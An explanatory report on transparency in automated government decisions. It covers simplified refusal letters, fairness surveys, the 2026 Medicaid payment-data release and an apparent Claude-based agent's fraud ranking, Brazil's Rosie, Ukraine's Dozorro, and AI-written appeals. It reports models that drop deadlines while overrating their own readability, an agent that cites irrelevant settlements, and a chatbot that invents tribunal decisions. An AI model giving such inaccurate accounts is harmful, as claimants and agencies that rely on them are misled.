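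But people who choose between two texts may not notice what the simpler one leaves out. *A Generative AI approach for creating and validating simplified versions* tested models on government documents and found that all of them commonly omitted critical information. The models also overestimated how readable and understandable the results were, so an agency cannot safely rely on another model to check them. For example, a refusal letter might become much easier to read partly because the software had dropped the deadline for appeal, and readers would then like the letter more but be less able to dispute the decision.

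A better test would give people either the original or the simplified letter, then ask them when the appeal is due, which figure the office used and whether that figure matches a payslip. These questions have right answers, and the agency could write them for any letter it sends.

### What people ask for

In July 2021 the German Internet Panel, a long-running online survey with a random sample, asked respondents to judge the fairness of invented automated decisions and to explain their judgment in their own words. *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* sorted 3,697 answers into 23 categories and four themes: the human element in decisions, shortcomings of the data, the social impact of AI, and the properties of the technology. Respondents were therefore concerned with much more than how a model works. A diagram of the model would not help someone who thinks a person should decide, or who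 worries that the data leave out their circumstances.

Perceived fairness also depends on the kind of decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2018 American online experiment in which people judged algorithms and human managers about equally fair at assigning work and setting schedules, but thought algorithms less fair at hiring and evaluating staff. Checking whether a form is complete resembles scheduling, while deciding whether a parent acted with gross negligence, as the Dutch tax authority did, is closer to evaluating staff.

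In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), applicants for SNAP, the American programme that helps people with low incomes buy food, described refusals too vague to show them what to correct. They could not check how the office had calculated their benefit, and some did not understand that they could challenge the amount after being approved. They hoped a language model could identify the problem, help them appeal or reapply, and explain why each item counted.

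These applicants wanted a calculation they could check and a next step more than a description of the system.

Surveys of attitudes describe a decision and tell respondents that a machine made or helped make it. They therefore cannot show how many people know when a machine is involved in decisions about them, or how many would think to use the EU's right to an explanation.

### What technical explanations leave out

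Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, argue that most work on explaining AI is technical and hard for lay people to follow. They say it also covers the inside of the model but leaves out the organisation around it, including who commissioned the system and how staff use it, and gives people no way to change anything. A chart showing how much each fact contributed to a risk score can have all three faults.

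Murray-Rust and colleagues call transparency "meaningful" when it relates to people's own experience, makes action possible, and is something the agency can produce at a reasonable cost and without exposing other people's data. This goes further than Heald's effective transparency, which requires that an audience can use the information. They want agencies to start from residents' questions and give different people different explanations. They also want information to arrive quickly, since harm can build up while a person waits for it.

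The IRS's 2023 letters to partnerships about their balance sheets come close to this standard. The early Robodebt letters did not meet it because they left out the averaging rule.

For Murray-Rust and colleagues, action can also mean learning that one belongs to a group the system treats badly, or challenging the decision to buy the system. People cannot do either with only an individual letter. They need statistics on outcomes by group, such as those in the study of race and tax audits.

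The idea is an untested framework. It does not specify how much transparency is enough, and its parts can conflict, because explanations fitted to each person's life cost more than one text for everybody. The researchers concede that studying lived experience makes findings less precise and harder to measure. An agency could easily call its letters meaningful after a few workshops, but Belton and colleagues' test would show the problem if readers still missed the errors.

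### Volunteers and claimants

The people in these experiments differ from the people agencies most often flag. Belton and colleagues used an online panel with a median age of 38. Henning and Langenbach's participants were aged 18 to 69, which excludes most Medicare patients, and had to pass attention checks to finish. A parent with limited Dutch or an old man in severe pain might learn much less from the same letter. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* notes that in 2022 nearly all the evidence on how citizens judge the fairness of algorithms came from Western democracies, and that studies of trust often defined it incompletely or not at all.

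The tasks were easier in some ways than real disputes. Belton and colleagues warned participants that the algorithm could make errors and put the applicant's true details beside the explanation. Robodebt claimants had neither advantage. Participants also stood to earn only a few pence for a right answer, while a claimant may have next month's rent at stake. Claimants could do better or worse than participants as a result. Fear makes some people give up, but claimants may also read more carefully when their own money is at stake, and they know their own history best.

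In both the experiments and claimants' accounts, people value reasons about their own case more than general rules. The Canadian visa applicants were looking for such reasons on Reddit. SNAP applicants' complaints about vague refusals fit the low ratings that Henning and Langenbach's participants gave to letters without reasons.

The German experiment and the Medicare pilot differ on how a specific reason affects trust. In the German experiment, specific reasons made decisions seem fairer, but the researchers had written them for decisions with clear criteria and no mistakes. In the Medicare pilot, the refusal that named the wrong part of the patient's spine also gave a specific reason, but that reason could only lower confidence in the decision. The letter was still far more useful than one of the pilot's blank letters, because the doctor could see at once what was wrong, yet an agency that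 judged its letters by trust would count it as a failure.

A trial on real letters would settle more than another survey. Suppose an agency randomly sends the claimants it refuses either its current letter or a new one that lists the figures it used. Independent reviewers then recheck 1,000 refusals of each kind and find 100 wrong ones in each group. If 10 of the 100 people wrongly refused with the old letter had appealed, and 25 of the 100 with the new one, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The agency would also have to compare appeals against correct refusals, because a letter that made everyone more likely to appeal would increase appeals against wrong refusals without helping anyone tell a wrong decision from a right one.

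## Records of the public using open data and AI to examine institutions

Some officials and campaigners argue that people can now look beyond what an agency chooses to tell them, because governments publish records in bulk and anyone can ask an AI tool to search them. The biggest trial of that idea began on February 13, 2026, when the US health department (HHS) published seven years of payment records from Medicaid, which the states run with federal money.

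### 227 million rows

Each row of the file covers one combination of a billing provider, the provider who delivered the service, a procedure code and a month. It gives the number of claims, the number of patients and the amount Medicaid paid. Before its release, researchers needed permission to use such data from CMS, the agency that oversees Medicaid. Milliman's *HHS's Medicaid provider spending data* (2026) puts the wait for that permission at two to four months and the fee at $15,000 to $22,000 a year per user.

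The DOGE team at HHS released a file of Medicaid billing data and said it would have made the large autism fraud in Minnesota easy to detect, according to HFMA's *DOGE releases (then removes) Medicaid billing data to expand fraud oversight* (2026). Axios' *Musk declares victory with Medicaid data release* quotes Elon Musk's claim that "the level of fraud is easy to identify" from the file.

Payments for autism therapy in Minnesota rose from about $1 million in 2017 to $343 million in 2024, according to RealClearInvestigations' *Citizen Sleuths Spotlight Red Flags Galore in Government Spending* (2026). A chart of HHS's data file would show most of that rise, but it is easier to choose that chart if you already know about the fraud. The file contains no diagnoses, so it could not show whether the children had autism. It also ends in December 2024, more than a year before HHS published it, and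 Minnesota was already working on the fraud by then.

### Five hours with an AI agent

*Medicaid Fraud Signal Analysis*, a report posted online, examined all 227 million rows of the Medicaid claims data and checked providers against a federal list of people and companies barred from public health programmes. Another online analysis, *Anomalies in $1.09 Trillion of Medicaid Claims Data*, flagged 12 of 617,503 billing providers. One website added providers' addresses and phone numbers to the data, making them easier to visit or call, according to National Law Review's *DOGE's Attempt to Crowdsource Medicaid Fraud Scrutiny* (2026).

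The fullest account of an AI tool at work comes from DoltHub (2026), a database company that gave the file to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude. The agent wrote five tests, which flagged payments above $15,000 a claim, payments above $27,156 a patient, totals above $10 million from three or fewer procedure codes, very frequent claims, and companies billing on behalf of hundreds of other providers. The agent ranked providers mainly by how many tests flagged them, then searched the web for lawsuits and news about the top ten. The job took about five hours.

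After researching the top ten, the agent cleared four, including the one ranked first. Two supplied haemophilia drugs, which are among the most expensive in medicine, one was a county psychiatric hospital, and one was a home for people with developmental disabilities. Precision in the top ten was 60% at best, and nobody has confirmed the other six. The agent cited old legal settlements for two of those six, but both settlements concerned different billing. DoltHub concluded that Claude can find fraud, but the exercise shows only that it can find unusual billing quickly and dismiss some of its own mistakes.

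The agent also misread the amount paid per claim, as many human analysts do. Suppose two agencies each send a carer to a client 20 times in a month at $100 a visit. One files 20 claims and receives $100 per claim, while the other files a single claim for the month and receives $2,000 per claim for the same work.

The agent called one provider suspicious partly because it received $15,827 per claim for a service that usually costs $50 to $200 a day. But the file doesn't record how many days a claim covers. A fairer test uses the $39,545 the provider received per patient, which is probably a monthly figure because the file counts patients month by month. If every patient used the service every day, that would be about $1,300 a day. The provider still looks unusual at more than six times the top of the normal range, but the agent's comparison implied nearly 80 times.

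| Signal | Possible innocent cause | Missing fact that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| High payment per claim | One claim covers a whole month | Days or hours of service |
| Fast growth | A merger, or a state that expanded home care | Ownership, enrolment and payment rates |
| Only one or two procedure codes | A specialist clinic | Diagnoses |
| A huge total at one address | A company that bills for many others | Who finally received the money |

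### A fifth of the spending

Health policy analysts welcomed the release but objected to the claims about it. In *Before You Cry 'Fraud'*, Guyer, Herring and Nolan calculate that the file covers about a fifth of Medicaid spending, since it leaves out inpatient hospital care, nursing homes and pharmacy prescriptions. HHS had used the file to make a chart in which personal care, such as help with washing and dressing at home, was Medicaid's largest expense. The analysts put its actual share of spending at about 2.5% in 2023.

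Providers in the Medicaid data are also hard to compare. *What Newly Released Medicaid Data Do and Don't Tell Us* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, found that 10 of the 20 largest "providers" in an official example were state or local government agencies. The billing code for personal care can mean 15 minutes or a full day, while psychotherapy has a separate code for each length of visit.

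Comparing states is riskier still. Davis and Livshen (2026), in *Over easy or undercooked?*, added up the payments to providers in Utah and Alaska for 2023:

Utah: $703.7 million / 451,594 beneficiaries ≈ $1,560 each

Alaska: $964.7 million / 256,483 beneficiaries ≈ $3,760 each

Alaska appears to spend more than twice as much per person as Utah. But private managed care plans cover 77% of Utah's beneficiaries and none of Alaska's, and the file may be missing many of those plans' payments. Care may also cost more in Alaska. An AI tool given only the file could not choose between these explanations.

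Fraud does occur in home care. KFF's *Understanding Medicaid Home Care Amid CMS Focus on Potential Fraud and Abuse* (2026) cites 298 fraud convictions involving personal care attendants in fiscal year 2024, more than for any other type of provider, although the average from 2015 to 2022 was above 400. Victor Hunt, who runs a company that sells AI software to home-care agencies, examined the file and found stable billing at 93% of providers, according to a STAT article reproduced in Lambert's *Trump Administration Says Home Care Fraud Is 'rampant'*. Hunt has a business interest in the answer, and steady billing is weak evidence of honesty because a firm can bill for the same invented visits every month.

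### Withdrawn and restored

HHS had taken the file down by February 27, two weeks after the release, according to Schieber (2026), in *Trump Administration Drops Medicaid Data to Crackdown on Waste, Fraud, and Abuse*. A notice on the site described it as "temporarily unavailable while we make improvements" but did not specify the improvements. By mid-March, a copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, was also gone. The official page was still down as of April 2, though Milliman noted that copies were widely available elsewhere.

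That same day CMS filed its *Notice of Public Data Asset Release* (2026), which lists the Medicaid file among its public data "with disclosure avoidance techniques applied", that is, with changes that make people harder to identify. By June the file was back in the HHS (2026) online catalogue.

The wording of the notice suggests that privacy was part of the problem. The original file left out rows with fewer than 12 claims, but one patient who has therapy three times a week can produce 12 claims in a month. In July CMS announced two more datasets, on drug payments and on which providers are enrolled. According to Learn Laws' *CMS Unveils New Medicaid Data Assets to Enhance Transparency and Combat Fraud* (2026), the cut-off for these is 12 patients, and the totals may include claims Medicaid refused to pay.

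### Brooklyn, New Orleans and Ohio

Jennica Pounds, who posts online as DataRepublican, pointed out that nearly $4 billion in Medicaid claims went to one Brooklyn ZIP code with about 30,000 residents. New York officials did not dispute the number but explained that companies there bill centrally and pass the money on to many others. Pounds later told RealClearInvestigations that she did not think the New York data alone contained signs of fraud.

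The same outlet used an analyst's map of the data to visit half a dozen providers around New Orleans and found only two open at the listed address, though a firm can move without updating a register. It concluded that neither its visits nor the analysts' work gave clear evidence of anything illegal.

In Ohio, Luke Rosiak, a reporter for the conservative outlet The Daily Wire, used the file to choose which offices to visit and spent two months on visits and interviews. He told a US Senate committee that 94 Medicaid companies in one building had billed more than $66 million over several years, and that almost all the offices he visited there and nearby were empty, some with months of mail piling up. On May 4 Vice President JD Vance directed the federal anti-fraud task force to look into the findings, according to NTD's *Ohio Faces Scrutiny Over $1 Billion in Medicaid for In-Home Care*.

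A month later the state suspended payments to 49 home health providers while it investigated them. The Daily Wire's *Ohio Suspends Dozens Of Medicaid 'Home Health' Firms* says the suspended firms it had already identified had billed at least $322 million. The Ohio Department of Medicaid's *Ohio Medicaid Initiates First Provider Suspensions Under Governor DeWine's Anti-Fraud Executive Order* credits the list to the department's own upgraded analytics, not to the reporter. The department told The Daily Signal that it had been investigating before the series appeared, and that some of the companies Rosiak named no longer billed Medicaid. Both accounts could be partly true, since publicity can speed up an open investigation.

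Ohio also announced criminal charges that month over an alleged $42 million. The department says its own checks led to those cases, and Statehouse News Bureau (2026) quotes an official as saying work on one started at the beginning of the year, before HHS published the file. The reports on Brooklyn, New Orleans and Ohio describe no conviction that began with the public data. A suspension requires only a credible allegation, so it does not establish fraud.

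If payments to an honest home care agency are suspended during an investigation and it cannot pay its carers, its clients may have no one to help them out of bed. Kasler (2026) reports in *Disabled Ohioans sound alarm at big, sudden changes to Medicaid home health* that dozens of disabled Ohioans and their advocates crowded into a legislative hearing to describe their fears about sudden changes to home care.

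### Payments without decisions

The Medicaid file shows which firms and clinics a state pays, but almost nothing about the state's own conduct, such as how it set its rates, why it approved an owner, or which patients it turned down. Rosiak complained that officials had let people with fraud convictions run Medicaid companies, which he could not have learned from a table of payments. CMS published payments to more than 600,000 billing providers in February, but in June 31 members of Congress were still asking it how many requests the contractors in its WISeR pilot had refused.

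### Rosie and the deputies' receipts

In 2016, a group of Brazilian programmers raised money from the public for Operação Serenata de Amor, a project to examine politicians' expenses. It was named after a brand of chocolate, an allusion to a Swedish scandal in which a minister had bought Toblerone and other items on an official card. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies already published its members' expense claims, but few people had time to read them.

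The group's program, Rosie, used simple statistics and fixed rules. It looked for meals that cost far more than usual, purchases from companies that had closed, and expenses on the same day in places too far apart for one person to visit. It posted suspicious claims on Twitter, tagged the deputy and asked readers to help check them. The deputy could answer in public, whereas a public answer from a care agency on an anonymous fraud ranking usually has no effect.

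Rosie flagged more than 8,000 claims worth about R$3.6 million, by the project's count. In early 2017 volunteers checked some of them by hand and sent the Chamber 629 complaints about 216 deputies. One deputy repaid the cost of 13 meals claimed for a single day. The sums were small and most flags never became complaints, so checking was the bottleneck, as it was for the auditors who receive Alice's alerts. But the rules were easier to apply than Medicaid's, because the allowance covers the deputy's own meals and anyone can see that 13 in one day is too many.

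The non-profit Open Knowledge Brasil took over the project in 2018. Its developers later turned to Querido Diário, which makes the official gazettes of Brazilian towns searchable. Rosie's code is still public, but a program like this needs people to keep checking what it flags, and volunteers often leave.

### Ukraine's purchasing system

Ukraine went further by publishing decisions as well as payments. Its electronic purchasing system, ProZorro, became compulsory for public buyers in 2016 and shows the notice, the bids, the reasons for disqualifying a bidder and the contract. The same year, the Ukrainian branch of the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International set up a monitoring site called Dozorro, where suppliers and residents can comment on purchases. Dozorro's member groups review suspicious tenders and complain to the buyer, auditors or prosecutors.

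In 2018 Dozorro added a model to rate the risk of new tenders, trained on some 3,500 tenders that about 20 procurement experts had marked as risky or not. Transparency International Ukraine reported that, compared with a search using fixed warning signs, the model found 26% more tenders with an unjustified winner, 37% more with a groundless disqualification, and 298% more with signs of collusion between bidders. These figures are for suspected violations, not proven ones. The increase in suspected collusion could mean that the model detected patterns the fixed signs missed, or that it raised more false alarms.

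ProZorro publishes the buyer's reasons for disqualifying a bidder, so the bidder can compare them with the documents it submitted and has something to dispute. Brazil's Alice doesn't give affected firms this opportunity, because only officials receive its alerts.

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's government let public bodies buy without competition. That October it restored competitive bidding for most purchases, with some details withheld for security. Dozorro continues to monitor purchases, but open data did little to expose one of the war's best-known purchasing scandals. In January 2023 the journalist Yurii Nikolov published a defence ministry food contract that was not in the open data. It priced eggs at 17 hryvnias each, more than twice what they cost in Kyiv's shops. A deputy minister resigned, and parliament then required the military to publish unit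 prices for goods that were not secret.

### Appeals written with a chatbot

AI can also help someone with a single refusal. A claimant can give a language model the letter, the rules and some payslips, and ask whether the decision follows from them and what to send back. This makes it easier to understand how one office handled one file. It works best when the letter gives a specific reason. A model can't explain a refusal from a blank letter like those some Medicare doctors received.

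Figures on how often such appeals succeed come mostly from companies that sell them. Claimable, an American company that uses AI to prepare appeals against health insurers, has reported success rates above 80%. Private Medicare plans were overturning about three-quarters of appealed refusals before chatbots existed, so the rate alone doesn't show that AI writes better appeals. The rate also depends on which refusals customers choose to contest and which treatments Claimable handles.

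The larger effect may be on how many people appeal. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 1,000 people's claims. If 1% of them appeal and 75% of those appeals succeed, the office corrects seven or eight mistakes. If free software raised the share who appeal to 10% and the success rate fell to 60%, the office would correct 60 mistakes. Anyone tracking only the success rate would see a decline.

AI errors can harm the person who signs the appeal. In 2023 Felicity Harber, who was contesting a British tax penalty of about £3,265, cited nine earlier decisions that seemed to support her but did not exist. Tribunal members and HMRC's representative spent time looking for them. The tribunal found that an AI system had generated the decisions and accepted that she had not known, but she lost her case. A model connected to a legal database is less likely to invent decisions, but the claimants with the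 least money and legal knowledge are the least able to check whether a decision is real.

Using a chatbot also makes the claimant more visible. To get a useful appeal, the claimant may have to give it medical records, bank statements or an account of a family dispute, and the company that runs the model may keep them.

### The cost of answering

A request for official records is even easier to generate, because the writer doesn't need a case. Tom Elsbury asked HMRC specific questions, which helped him show that HMRC had not answered them. A chatbot told to "ask for everything about how the council uses AI" will produce a polite, well-organized letter that the council can refuse as too expensive.

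British law limits freedom of information requests by staff time. A government department can refuse a request if finding the information would take more than 24 hours, and a council can refuse if it would take more than 18. If 50 residents each get a chatbot to ask a council about parking fines, and each request takes six hours, the council must spend 300 hours on them, or eight weeks of one person's work. The council may combine requests from people who are acting together, but that doesn't include strangers who happen to use the same software.

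The number of records requests written with AI is hard to measure, because an office can't tell whether a person or AI wrote a clear letter. US federal agencies received about 1.5 million Freedom of Information Act requests in fiscal year 2024, roughly 25% more than the year before. Most went to the Department of Homeland Security, largely from people seeking immigration files, so AI is unlikely to explain much of the rise. Longer queues would hurt those people most, because many need their files for court hearings with fixed dates.
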